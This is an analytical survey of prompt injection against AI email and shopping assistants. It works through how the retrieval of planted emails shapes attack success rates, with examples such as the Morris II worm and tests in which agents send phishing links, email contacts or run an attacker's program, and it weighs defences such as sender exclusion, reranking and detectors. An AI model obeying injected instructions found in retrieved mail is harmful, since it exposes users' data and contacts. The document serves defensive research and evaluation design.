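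The next table shows the same check for all the goals. Each prediction is the retrieval rate multiplied by the always-read result for the same goal and model.

| Attacker's goal | Model | Copied question, predicted | Copied question, observed | Prefix and question, predicted | Prefix and question, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | GPT-4o | 4% | 14% | 4% | 16% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
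| Add a phishing link to outgoing mail | GPT-4o | 43% | 38% | 77% | 84% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 51% | 87% | 74% |
| Copy the malicious text into outgoing mail | GPT-4o | 1% | 8% | 1% | 18% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 46% | 83% | 64% |
| Email every contact | GPT-4o | 100% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 64% | 47% | 84% |
| Run a program | GPT-4o | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 18% | 4% | 22% |
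| Run a program, team of agents | GPT-4o | 58% | 56% | 58% | 80% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 56% | 54% | 36% |

For emails with only the copied question, the predictions are off by an average of 6 percentage points. For emails that also have the prefix, the average error is 14 points and the largest is 37. The search found these emails almost every time, so retrieval can't explain the larger errors. They come from the other factor, because the models treated the prepared emails differently from the bare instructions.

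In seven of the twelve cases with both additions, the attack succeeded more often than the always-read test predicted. Chang and colleagues suggest that when the planted email matches the question more closely, the agent is more likely to follow its instructions as well as to retrieve it. In one of their logs, which fits this explanation, the agent called the planted email the most relevant one, took its instructions as the way to answer the user's question and began to carry them out. Without the additions, the instructions have no visible connection with the question, so a model may be less likely to treat them as part of the task.

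The same additions sometimes made the attack less successful, as in GPT-4o-mini's results for copying the malicious text and for the team of agents. Chang and colleagues attribute the team result to the smaller model's unstable instruction-following. Chance may also have contributed, since GPT-4o-mini's always-read result for the team, 54%, had a standard deviation of 23 points across the five repetitions.

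The assistant's design affected the attack's success much more than any of this. The search retrieved the planted email in every trial, but GPT-4o ran the attacker's program in 2% to 4% of trials when it worked alone and in 56% to 80% when it worked in a team of agents. Chang and colleagues think this is because the agent that runs programs trusted code from a teammate and never saw the email the code came from. Attacks can therefore succeed much more often on one product than on another with the same retrieval rate.

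Retrieving the email can also do harm that the success rate doesn't include. In another log, the planted email told the agent to give a fixed answer. The agent instead reported that it had found a relevant email with odd instructions, so the attack failed by the researchers' definition. But the agent also told the user that it couldn't provide the figures she had asked for.

### The Morris II worm

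Morris II, an experimental worm that Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented in 2024, relied on a more general kind of preparation. Its creators couldn't know what the user of each newly targeted assistant would ask, so, according to Chang and colleagues, they put a harmless introduction to the company, for example from Wikipedia, in front of the instructions.

Chang and colleagues report that this method's retrieval rate was "effectively zero" in their setting. They give no exact figure and don't specify whether they mean the Enron mailbox or the search collections, but the result is plausible for either. An introduction to Enron resembles much of the company's mail a little, but doesn't closely match any particular message or question. For example, one of the ten Enron questions asks how to correct entry errors in a named trading system. To reach the top five for that question, the introduction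 would have to rank above the employee's own emails about trades and corrections.

The same email could be retrieved much more often under other test conditions. Suppose a mailbox contains 60 genuine emails, and an introduction to the company matches the query better than 30 of them. The introduction then ranks 31st, so an assistant that retrieves five emails will miss it, while one that retrieves 40 will include it. If the user instead asks what the company does, the introduction could easily rank first. Morris II could therefore have a high retrieval rate in a test with broad requests or a large k, and a rate near zero in a test with specific questions and a k of 5.

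Semantic search should retrieve EchoLeak's sprayed email, which named many specific subjects, more often than a single general introduction. None of the studies described here compares the two in the same mailbox, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

For a worm, the retrieval rate also determines whether it spreads at all. The average number of new infections from each infected mailbox is

new infections = recipients × chance that a recipient's assistant retrieves the email × chance that it then passes the email on

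and the worm dies out if this number is below 1. With 50 recipients, a retrieval chance of 1% and a 50% chance of passing the email on, the result is 0.25. If the retrieval chance is 10%, it is 2.5 and the worm grows. These inputs are invented, but they show why a small change in retrieval can matter more to a worm than to an attack on one person.

### Would the rates hold in a larger mailbox?

A planted email that always reaches the top five in a small mailbox may rarely do so in a large one. Suppose each genuine email has a chance c of matching the query better than the planted email does, independently of the others. The planted email gets into the top five if no more than four of the N genuine emails beat it, which has a probability of

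P = Σ C(N, i) × cⁱ × (1 − c)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to 4

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i emails from N.

| Chance that a genuine email beats the planted one (c) | 50 emails | 500 emails | 5,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 100% | about 100% | 44% |
| 1% | about 100% | 44% | about 0% |
| 5% | 90% | about 0% | about 0% |

In a test on a mailbox of 50, all three of these emails would look like successes for the attacker, although two would have almost no chance of being retrieved from a mailbox of 5,000. The Enron employee had more than 50 emails, but Chang and colleagues don't say how many more, so their results for the copied question may not generalize to someone with ten years of mail.

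The table assumes that the larger mailbox contains the same mix of subjects, which would be roughly true if its owner had done the same job for longer. If the extra mail were mostly newsletters and calendar notices, the mix would be different, and the extra mail wouldn't compete for retrieval with an email about energy trades.

An optimised prefix should work better than a copied question in a large mailbox. Chang and colleagues' prefixes reached the top five for most questions even in collections of several million documents, so very few genuine emails can rank above an email with such a prefix. In those tests, however, the search used exactly the question for which the attacker had built the prefix. In the Enron test, an agent reworded the question, but the collection was much smaller. Neither shows how well the prefix works when the mailbox is large and the agent writes its own query,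 as in many current products.

### What a realistic test would need

None of the studies described here combines a large real mailbox, questions from real users and a current product. The Enron mail is more than 20 years old. In the earlier tests on working software, the 63 email agents were asked for the latest email, and no retrieval rates were published for the attacks on Copilot.

Generating test questions from the mailbox could make the measured retrieval rate too low or too high. The mailbox is likely to contain genuine emails on the subject of each question, and these compete with the planted one. Real users also ask about things that nobody has written to them about, and a planted email on such a subject would face almost no competition. But people often look for a colleague's message, and an agent that searches by sender would leave out the planted email. The net effect depends on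 how often people make each kind of request, which neither mailbox study measured.

For a more realistic test, researchers could plant a harmless email in the mailboxes of consenting volunteers and put the volunteers' own past questions to the assistant. They would also need a record of which messages the assistant retrieved. Researchers can easily log this in an experimental system, but a commercial product may show only the messages it cites in its answer. An email can enter the context without being cited, so counting citations would underestimate the retrieval rate.

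The test would also need many more than ten requests. If an outsider's email has a 1% chance of entering the context for a typical request, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in any of ten requests, and researchers would probably report a retrieval rate of zero. With 300 independent requests, they would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

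## How far do tests that skip retrieval misstate the risk?

Most published attack rates for AI agents come from tests in which the agent is almost certain to encounter the injected text. AgentDojo, for example, puts this text only into the output of tools that the user's task requires, because Debenedetti and colleagues wanted the injections in places the model actually queries. If the task is to count the appointments on a certain day, the attacker's text goes into the calendar tool's output. The benchmark was still current in 2026, when *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* described its marked injection points as places where untrusted data would naturally appear, such as email bodies.

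In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In their main test, a script opens the page with the injection before the agent starts work, because GPT-4o often failed to find the page, and an agent that never sees an injection hasn't shown that it can resist one. They also ran 50 high-risk tasks from the normal starting point, so the two setups can be compared directly.

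| Agent | Attack success, starting at the injection | Attack success, starting normally |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 94% | 42% |
| Operator | 46% | 10% |

Failure to reach the page explains only part of the drop. The attack on Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in 25 tasks. The agent got lost in 15 of them, and in the other ten it ignored the injection or didn't finish the attacker's task. Liao and colleagues also picked these 50 tasks because attacks on them succeeded most often, so the success rate was likely to be somewhat lower on a new run anyway.

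Among newer agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached the page every time, and Opus 4.5 failed in only two of 46 tasks. A mailbox search is a different obstacle, because an email's rank depends on the search engine and the competing mail. A more capable agent may write better queries, but these could raise the rank of the genuine emails as easily as that of the planted one.

A test meant to guarantee delivery may also fail to deliver the attack. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark in which 39 of 43 injected texts never reached the simulated files and emails, because the software recognised only four exact descriptions of where to put them. The software raised no error and counted all 43 as attacks. The resulting percentage was neither the success rate for attacks the assistant had read nor an end-to-end success rate.

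### Putting the search back

The cleanest measurement of how search affects these attacks comes from Yin and colleagues, who tested seven attacks on a simulated shopping assistant. They took 200 queries for keyword search and 200 for semantic search from a collection of Amazon products. For each query, they added text to the description of the product that originally ranked tenth. The search passed ten products to a reranker, which passed five to the model, which recommended three. An attack succeeded if the altered product was among those three.

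Each attack was run in two ways. With fixed search results, the altered description replaced the original at the same position in the list, regardless of its new wording. In the full pipeline, the software indexed the altered description and searched again. The reranker ran both times, so the difference between the results comes from the search.

The seven attacks were of three kinds. One attack appended the same override instruction to every product. Three (CORE-reason, CORE-review and TAP) used a language model to write and revise the text. The other three were gradient-based, meaning they used the target model's internal workings to choose a string of tokens. The table averages the keyword and semantic results.

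| Attack | Still in the top ten after the search | Success with fixed search results | Success in the full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override instruction | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| CORE-reason | 95% | 50% | 54% |
| CORE-review | 92% | 55% | 47% |
| TAP | 88% | 57% | 40% |
| Gradient-based (average of three) | 75% | 2% | 1% |

About a fifth of the attacked products dropped out of the search results. This affected the override instruction most, because it diluted the product description with words unrelated to the customer's query. CORE-reason did better in the full pipeline than with fixed results because its text repeats the query several times, so the search ranked the product higher.

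Yin and colleagues report an average drop of 13.8% for the effective attacks. In their detailed results, the drop averages 12.4 percentage points for the four attacks that aren't gradient-based. The gradient-based attacks succeeded about 2% of the time or less with search, but they had done hardly any better with fixed results, so the search did little to stop them.

The fixed results also ranked TAP first of the three model-written attacks and CORE-reason last, the reverse of their order in the full pipeline. A developer who relied on the fixed results would have concentrated on the wrong attack.

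The search affected how often the model saw the text much more than how the model responded to it. Dividing each attack's success rate by the share of cases in which the product reached the model gives the success rate once the text was read. This rate was 95% for TAP with fixed results and 94% in the full pipeline, and 79% in both for CORE-reason. It fell from 84% to 76% for CORE-review and rose from 63% to 72% for the override instruction. Multiplying a retrieval rate by a success rate would therefore have predicted the full-pipeline results fairly well here, because the text was identical in both runs. In the Enron test, this method was least accurate for emails with an added prefix that the always-read condition had left out.

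### Reranking can help the attacker

Adding the reranker raised attack success by an average of 16.5 percentage points compared with giving all ten products straight to the model. Cutting the list from ten products to five then lowered it by 4.6 points. The reranker, itself a language model (Qwen3-8B), moved many of the attacked products towards the top of the list, and the model that wrote the recommendations favoured products near the top.

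By contrast, the trained reranker in the tests by Yang and colleagues removed almost all explicit instructions. One likely reason is that it only scores relevance, while a general language model asked to sort a list can follow an injected instruction about the order.

A test that skips both the search and the reranker can understate an attack's success rate. When Yin and colleagues gave the ten products directly to the model, with the attacked one last, CORE-reason and CORE-review each succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with 54% and 47% in the full pipeline. The same test overstated TAP's success rate, which was 78% when the products were given directly and 40% in the full pipeline.

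These figures also depend on where the researchers put the attacked item. In AgentDojo, injections worked best near the end of a tool's output, while the shopping model favored products near the beginning. In a real assistant, the retrieval ranking would determine the item's position.

### Would email behave like product search?

The attacked products were already in the top ten, an advantage that a planted email lacks. Human judges had labelled a quarter of them irrelevant to the query, but each had reached tenth place with a genuine description, and the attack only had to avoid losing that place. A planted email has to gain a place first, which Chang and colleagues' bare instructions never did in their search collections. The 80% survival rate for products therefore can't be used to estimate how often a stranger's email would be retrieved.

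Starting rank mattered even among the products. When Yin and colleagues attacked products that ranked sixth instead of tenth, 88.5% stayed in the top ten. With semantic search, average success for these products was slightly higher in the full pipeline (34%) than with fixed results (31%), and CORE-reason rose from 55% to 76%. Something similar might happen with an email sent from a colleague's hijacked account in a conversation the user often asks about.

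An email sender has more freedom than a seller, who must keep describing the product, because the sender can write the whole message around the expected question. The attacker's goal also differs. A shopping assistant is supposed to recommend products, so an attack only has to change which ones it picks, while an email attack may need the assistant to take an action unrelated to the user's request.

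Yin and colleagues also used one fairly small model for both reranking and answering, and chose it partly because it was vulnerable to such attacks. Their success rates are probably higher than attackers would achieve against the leading assistants of late 2026. The comparison between the two kinds of test should apply to those assistants better than the rates do.

### Measuring each link separately

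Some assistants keep a memory of facts about the user and fetch the relevant ones in later conversations. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied attacks in which a document tricks the assistant into storing a false memory. The attack works only if the assistant stores the memory, retrieves it later and acts on it, so

end-to-end success = storage rate × retrieval rate × success once retrieved

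The last two factors match the two that matter for a planted email. The researchers measured them by adding the false memories to the store directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model, stored only 15 false memories from the cases involving agent actions, so they would otherwise have had almost nothing to measure for it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of the AI agent OpenClaw, also loaded the poisoned content in advance where its first stage was unreliable, and measured the second stage alone.

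Pulipaka and colleagues also asked both related and unrelated questions, a comparison that email studies have mostly neglected. In the tests of agent actions, assistants built on six models retrieved the false memory for 94% to 98% of related requests and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once they had retrieved it, they acted on it in 60% to 89% of related cases and 6% to 17% of unrelated ones, so both retrieval and action were more likely when the request was related.

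The correlation can be large enough to spoil a calculation. For GPT-5.5, the retrieval rate was 96% for related requests and 13% for unrelated ones, and success once retrieved was 79% and 13%. With equal numbers of each, the averages are 54.5% and 46%, and multiplying them gives 25%. The correct method multiplies within each group first:

(0.96 × 0.79 + 0.13 × 0.13) / 2 = 0.39

so the shortcut misses more than a third of the successes. The equal split is also the researchers' choice. If only one request in 20 were related to the memory, the same figures would give 5% per request.

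With storage included, end-to-end success across the models ranged from 3% to 66% for related requests and from 0% to 5% for unrelated ones. The 3% must be Claude Sonnet 4.6's result, since it rarely stored the memory. A mailbox usually holds far more text than an assistant's memory, so an unrelated request would probably retrieve a planted email less than 13% of the time.

### Successes that have another cause

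Multiplying the factors makes sense only if "success" means that the attacker's text caused the result. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, checked this for attacks that plant false information in a document collection. They asked a small Llama model 100 questions and counted the answers that contained the attacker's false claim. With one planted passage per question, 60 answers did. But the model had made the same false claim in 17 answers before anything was planted.

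Counting matching words also doesn't distinguish repeating a claim from endorsing it. Dahal and Xiong had a second model judge the same 100 answers, and it classified 35 as endorsing the false claim and nine as uncertain. The reported success rate for these answers could therefore be 60% by word matching or 35% by the second model's judgment.

How much this matters for email depends on the attacker's goal. An assistant is unlikely to forward private messages to a stranger unprompted, so the rate without an attack should be close to zero. If the attacker wants to change an answer or make a message seem urgent, the assistant may sometimes produce that result without an attack.

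### A ceiling for some senders, a poor estimate for most

When the attacker is determined, it is sensible to base security decisions on tests that assume the assistant always reads the email. Such an attacker can learn what the victim is working on, send several messages and wait. In the LLMail-Inject contest and the Enron mailbox, where the attacker knew the subject, the search stopped few planted emails. It gives no protection when the user asks the assistant to go through the whole inbox. A developer who can't tell which customers will face a determined attacker has good reason to assume that the email will be read.

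Since the figure is an upper limit only for the wording tested, the test should use the best text available to the attacker, including anything added to get it retrieved. An attacker with an account on the same assistant can try ten versions first and send only the one that works. AgentDojo's optional measure for this counts a case as a success if any attack in a set succeeds.

The same figure can be badly wrong as an estimate of everyday risk. Suppose a model follows 20% of the injected instructions it reads. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar average, 19.6%, for agents doing computer tasks, although the rate for email could differ. If the attacker's email enters the context in 2% of searches, the attack succeeds in 0.4% of searches. The 20% figure, which assumes the model always reads the email, is then 50 times too high for a single search.

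The figure can also hide differences between products. Two assistants that use the same model may both score 20%, even if one excludes outside email from its searches and the other doesn't. A company choosing between them wouldn't learn of this difference from the test, though it matters most to the company.

### From one search to many

People search their mail more than once, and the gap narrows as the searches add up. Write r for the chance that a search retrieves the planted email, s for the chance that the model obeys once it has read it, and n for the number of searches. If the searches are independent,

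chance that the email is read at least once = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r at 2% and 50 searches, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%.

The chance that the attack succeeds depends on what a 20% success rate means. It could mean that every reading is a fresh trial, so that the same text may fail on Monday and work on Tuesday. Then

chance of success = 1 − (1 − r × s)ⁿ = 1 − 0.996⁵⁰ = 18%

It could also mean that a given text either always works on this model or never does, and that one text in five works. Repeated readings then add nothing after the first, and

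chance of success = s × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ] = 0.20 × 0.64 = 13%

| Searches | Email read at least once | Success if each reading is a fresh trial | Success if a text always or never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 18% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 64% | 18% | 13% |
| 100 | 87% | 33% | 17% |
| 250 | 99% | 63% | 20% |

The 20% figure, which assumes the assistant always reads the attacker's email, is far too high for one search. If each reading is an independent trial, it is about right for 50 searches and too low for 100. It is an upper bound on the risk per reading, but it is an upper bound over a longer period only if a given text works either every time or never.

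For a given average s, the true figure lies between the two columns. If half the texts never work and the other half work 40% of the time, the chance over 50 searches is 16.5%. The tests of 63 email agents suggest that repeated attempts are closer to fresh trials, since a single attempt succeeded about half the time but repeated attempts eventually succeeded on every combination of agent and model. Running each text many times in an always-read test, and reporting the results for each text separately, could settle the question for a particular model.

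If each text either works every time the assistant reads it or never works, a sender who can test texts in advance will pick one that works. This raises the chance of success once the text is read from 20% to 100%, and the chance of success over 50 searches from 13% to 64%.

The searches may not be independent either. Suppose the 2% is an average over a company in which one employee in ten is expecting a child and asks about parental leave in 20% of searches, while the others never ask. Over 50 searches, an email about leave will almost certainly be retrieved for each employee expecting a child and never for the others. The chance that a randomly chosen employee's assistant reads it is then 10%, rather than the 64% that independent searches would give. The chance that the attack succeeds is about 9% if each reading is a fresh trial, or 2% if a given text either always works or never does.

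### Many recipients

The expected number of successes rises in proportion to the number of people who receive the email. The chance of at least one success depends on how alike the recipients' assistants are. The next table uses the same figures, with 50 searches per person. The always-or-never columns assume that everyone uses the same assistant and receives the same text, so the text works on all of the assistants or none.

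| Recipients | Expected successes, fresh trials | Expected successes, always or never | At least one success, fresh trials | At least one success, always or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 18% | 13% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 87% | 20% |
| 100 | 18 | 13 | nearly 100% | 20% |

If each attempt is an independent trial, an attacker who writes to 100 people can expect about 18 successes. If a text either always works or never works, the expected number differs by less than a third, but four in five such mailings achieve nothing and one in five succeeds against about 64 people at once. A company that gives all its staff the same assistant may face the second kind of risk.

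Both cases assume that every copy arrives. Emailing 100 colleagues gives the spam filter more chances to detect a pattern, and if it blocks every copy, the attack fails for all of them. The attacker may also need only one success, for example if several recipients can open the same confidential file.

### What an evaluation should report

Most studies already have the data that readers would need for these calculations, or could collect it cheaply. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, built a benchmark of 6,200 social-media-style pages that runs indexing, search and answering, and reports changes in search rank beside attack success. A typical query took about one second, so cost is a weak reason for leaving out the search. A useful report on an email assistant would include the following:

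- How the injected text got into the context, and where in the context it was. If the researchers placed it there, they should call the result a success rate once read. The terms are easy to confuse: Pulipaka and colleagues' introduction gives 60–89% as a retrieval rate, but their results show that it is the rate of use after retrieval.
- The number of runs in which the text actually reached the model. Shaw's corrected software refuses to start if an injection is in a file or email that the task will never read.
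- The retrieval rate over all requests, with related and unrelated requests shown separately. Dahal and Xiong keep the questions for which the search returned no planted passage, and without such cases a retrieval rate can't be calculated.
- Success once read for exactly the text that the search retrieved, and a directly measured end-to-end rate to check the multiplication.
- The search conditions: the size of the mailbox, how many genuine emails concern the subject, the search method, the number of results passed on, any reranker, and what the attacker knew about the question.
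- Results for each text over repeated runs, so that readers can tell fresh trials from texts that always or never work.
- The rate without an attack, and a strict definition of success. Shaw found that counting any use of the tool the attacker wanted gave a success rate of 21.7%. Checking what the agent had done with the tool gave 1.2% for the same runs.
- How far the failed attacks got. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, the agents engaged with injected pop-ups in 52.4% of cases, but the attacker's goal was met in only 17.1%.

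Recording whether the model read the injected text is hard. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) analysed 15,960 attack runs and searched the transcripts for that text. When the text was in a local file, the search found it in 69% of runs, and 66% of those ended in an unsafe action. Those unsafe runs make up about 46% of all local-file runs, but 56% of all local-file runs ended in an unsafe action. In 267 runs, the agent acted unsafely with no sign of the injection in the transcript. Either the search missed the injection or the agent would have acted unsafely anyway, and only matching runs without the injection could show which.

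## What can be changed in retrieval to keep planted emails out?

An assistant's developer or the company using the assistant can exclude an email from retrieval based on its sender, rank or content. Attackers write the content and can influence the ranking, so the sender is the hardest for them to change. But most outside senders are harmless, so excluding their emails also loses useful information.

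### Leaving out outside senders

The strictest rule is to ignore all mail from outside the organisation, as the optional Copilot setting described earlier does. According to Microsoft, Copilot compares the sender's domain with the organisation's own domains and doesn't inspect the body of the email. If they don't match, Copilot won't use, summarise or cite the email, and it shows the user a message that a company policy excluded some content.

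Microsoft's external-email rule would probably still let through an email from a colleague's hijacked account, or a stranger's email that a colleague has forwarded. It may also miss calendar invitations. Microsoft doesn't mention them in its description of the rule, and its related rule for emails with sensitivity labels doesn't cover them.

The setting also hides outside mail that arrived before the administrator turned it on, including planted emails already in the mailbox. However, Office 365 for IT Pros points out that users can suddenly get different answers to the same question. Microsoft says policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP for Copilot Customizes Data Access Messages* reports that policies of this kind can take days because the software has to process existing messages.

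Few companies are likely to be using the setting yet, because Microsoft has delayed its general release. Microsoft (2026) first planned the release for July 2026, but Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) now gives June 2027. *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat* (Ferreira, 2025) reposted an earlier Microsoft announcement of a narrower control aimed at "unfamiliar domains", which might not have affected emails from a company's regular clients and suppliers.

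### What the exclusion costs

Suppose an account manager and a personnel officer each ask their assistant 100 questions. The account manager works mostly with clients, so the answers to 70 of her questions are only in outside mail. The same is true of five of the personnel officer's questions. The table also shows a milder rule that excludes only mail from senders the user has never corresponded with.

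| | Account manager | Personnel officer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers lost if the assistant ignores all outside mail | 70 | 5 |
| Answers lost if it ignores only unknown senders | 10 | 2 |

Suppose each mailbox contains a planted email that enters the context in 2% of searches and succeeds in 20% of those cases. Over 100 questions, we would expect 0.4 successful attacks. Excluding all outside mail prevents them, but the account manager loses 70 / 0.4 = 175 answers for each attack prevented, and the personnel officer loses 12.5.

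Most mailboxes probably don't contain a planted email. If one in 100 does, the number of lost answers per prevented attack rises to 17,500 for the account manager and 1,250 for the personnel officer. If each lost answer means two minutes of searching by hand, that is about 580 hours for the account manager and 42 for the personnel officer. A company might accept 42 hours of searching to prevent the theft of a confidential file, but probably not 580. The milder rule would take about 83 hours of the account manager's time per prevented attack, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken over a client's account.

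These inputs are all invented, but they suggest that a company should choose the rule separately for each group of employees. That may be difficult because Microsoft says that Copilot policies don't support administrative units, which are groups of accounts, although Office 365 for IT Pros suggests using them to limit the block to likely targets such as executives. The rule also treats sister companies as outsiders if they have their own Microsoft 365 systems, even when an administrator has formally linked them.

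### Ranking unknown senders lower

A search engine can also keep outside mail but make it harder to retrieve. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance by a measure of its source's reliability. Applied to email, this gives

adjusted score = reliability of sender × similarity to question

If colleagues have a reliability of 1 and strangers have 0.7, a stranger's email can't score more than 0.7, whatever its wording. It therefore can't outrank a colleague's email that scores above 0.7.

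This helps only if enough such emails exist. In the toy mailbox, the planted email's score falls from 0.80 to 0.56, but it stays in third place because the next email scores 0.35 at most. In the search collections Chang et al. used, the fifth-best genuine document scored about 0.64 on average in one and 0.75 to 0.82 in another. If those documents were colleagues' emails, a limit of 0.7 would typically keep a stranger's email out of the top five in the second collection but not in the first.

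The same penalty applies to useful outside mail. A client's email that answers the question and has a similarity of 0.90 would score 0.63 and rank below a colleague's loosely related message at 0.65.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines three signals, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and drops any document whose total is below 0.35:

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × agreement with other documents + 0.20 × relevance

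Relevance gets the smallest weight because it is what the attacker tries to maximise. A document from an approved source scores at least 0.45, so this filter can never drop it. But an unknown source gets a source score of 0.5, which adds 0.225 to the total. A planted email from such a source with a relevance of 0.80 would total 0.225 + 0.16 = 0.385, enough to pass even if it agrees with no other result. In the experiments, the attacker's documents had a source score of only 0.1 because their sources were already tagged as poisoned, and a stranger's email has no such tag.

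An automatic reputation score could replace the tags, but it has its own weaknesses. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a critique of defences against poisoned documents, notes that honest new sources start with little history, while a trusted source that an attacker takes over keeps its good reputation until enough evidence builds up against it. If the system updates reputations from its own decisions, its errors can also reinforce themselves. For example, if it wrongly flagged a new client's first email, it would be more likely to flag the second.

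The search software also needs a record of who sent each chunk. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), current vector databases often store little information about trust, and future systems should preserve a text's origin through every step from indexing to the final answer.

### Separate searches, junk and unread mail

Another option is to keep outside mail in its own index and never put it in the same context as internal documents. A planted email could still reach the model, but the context would contain no confidential files. An agent would have to maintain the separation throughout a task, because an email retrieved in one search normally stays in the context during the next. The separation would make it harder to answer questions that need both kinds of source, such as whether a client's schedule clashes with the employee's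 leave. None of the studies described here tested this arrangement.

Retrieval can exclude junk mail, as Google's search tool for agents does by default, and users would lose little beyond the occasional genuine message that the spam filter misjudged. This could also hinder an attacker who spreads topics across many emails, because Microsoft now detects sudden surges of mail and sends them to the Junk folder. It would protect Copilot users only if Copilot ignores that folder, which is unclear.

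Excluding unread mail from retrieval would have blocked the attack on Superhuman and the ReLeak attacks on Copilot, at least until the recipient opened the emails. If the recipient opens everything, the rule only delays the attack. A delay can be enough when the assistant reads only the newest messages, since newer mail may displace the planted email before the recipient opens it. But an assistant that searches by topic can find the email any time after the recipient opens it. The rule would also prevent the assistant from telling people what they have missed, which is one of its most popular uses.

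### Limits on chunks and near-duplicates

Limiting how many chunks of each email the software indexes reduces the share of questions that a sprayed email can match, as the coverage sum for EchoLeak showed. But the limit also makes the later parts of long genuine emails, such as minutes or contracts, impossible to find.

Limiting how many chunks of one email a search can return would do less against spraying, but it can support other defences. *RAGSentinel* (2026) runs the retrieved documents through a separate model and drops any whose representations inside that model stand out from the rest. It kept attack success low on three datasets, even when the attackers knew how the whole system worked. Its mathematical guarantee requires most of the retrieved documents to be benign. If an assistant retrieves five chunks and three come from one planted email, the guarantee fails, but a limit of one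 chunk per email would restore it.

Dropping outliers from a mailbox search can remove the most useful message, since it may be unlike the others. For example, a search for parental leave might return four chatty replies from colleagues and one formal announcement with the answer.

Removing near-duplicates is meant to stop an attacker from filling the results with copies of one text. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a related method in an earlier system, TrustRAG, which groups retrieved documents by similarity and filters out suspicious ones. But duplicate removal usually keeps one copy, and the attacker needs only one.

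Filtering out texts that are too similar to each other would also do little against spraying. In the simplified model of a sprayed email, two chunks about unrelated topics have a similarity of 0.94 when the instructions make up most of each chunk, but only 0.50 when topic and instructions have equal weight. A filter that removes texts with a similarity above 0.9 would catch the first kind, but these would rarely be retrieved anyway, because their similarity to a relevant question is only 0.24. The filter would miss the second kind, whose similarity to a relevant question is 0.71.

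Ordinary email is full of near-duplicates because replies quote earlier messages. If a personnel officer corrects the number of weeks in one line above a long quotation, the software might keep the original email and drop the correction.

### Changing how the search works

Chang and colleagues found that rewording the user's question before the search gave no lasting protection. It cut retrieval of the planted text by less than 10% in most of the collections they tested, and the attack fully recovered once they prepared that text for several wordings. Filters for unusual text and random masking of words also failed against an attacker who adapted. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) notes that rewording can stop weaker attackers but often fails against stronger ones. Rewording can also lose a detail the user needed, such as an invoice number.

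Many developers would choose hybrid search, which combines keyword and semantic search, even without the security benefit, because it gives better results. In *Semantic Chameleon*, it blocked every attack that planted two documents and used the embedding model's internal workings to choose their wording, perhaps because those documents shared too few words with the question.

But in tests by Sung and colleagues, hybrid search did little to stop planted emails that copied the whole question, and in the toy mailbox it ranked the planted email higher than semantic search did. Hybrid search therefore defends better against elaborate wording than against an attacker who guesses the question well.

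Researchers have proposed other ways to make retrieval resist poisoning. *ProGRank* (2026) adjusts the search scores in a reranking step, using signals from the embedding model without changing the text. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) fetches more documents than usual, then filters them. *ProGRank* notes that attackers who adapt can degrade many defences, so results against fixed attacks are probably too optimistic. These methods were also designed for document collections, where several sources often confirm the same fact, whereas the right answer in a mailbox may be in a single email.

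### Screening the text

A detector can examine each retrieved text and remove any that seems to contain injected instructions. Yin and colleagues tested this on their shopping assistant with Prompt Guard 2, a small detector from Meta. They used it both as supplied and after fine-tuning (further training) on examples of the seven attacks.

They report an F1 score of 97.3% for the fine-tuned version. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are attacks, with recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags:

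F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if precision and recall are both high. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, while one that flags only a single obvious attack has perfect precision but poor recall.

In the detailed results, the average F1 is 96.9% when half the texts are attacks, but it falls to 81.2% when about one in ten is an attack, as in the shopping assistant's search results.

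| Attack | As supplied, half are attacks | Fine-tuned, half are attacks | Fine-tuned, one in ten is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override instruction | 95.6% | 98.6% | 79.2% |
| CORE-reason | 0% | 98.6% | 85.2% |
| CORE-review | 0.5% | 98.1% | 84.4% |
| TAP | 0% | 95.4% | 78.9% |
| Gradient-based (average of three) | 29.1% | 95.8% | 80.3% |

The fall comes mainly from false alarms. The published averages imply that with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 clean texts, the detector caught about 966 attacks and wrongly flagged 28 clean texts. With 9,000 clean texts instead, it caught about 950 attacks and wrongly flagged about 390 clean texts, so 29% of its alarms were false. Yin and colleagues attribute the fall to the larger number of clean texts. That explains most of the fall, but the share of clean texts flagged also seems to have risen, from about 2.8% to 4.4%.

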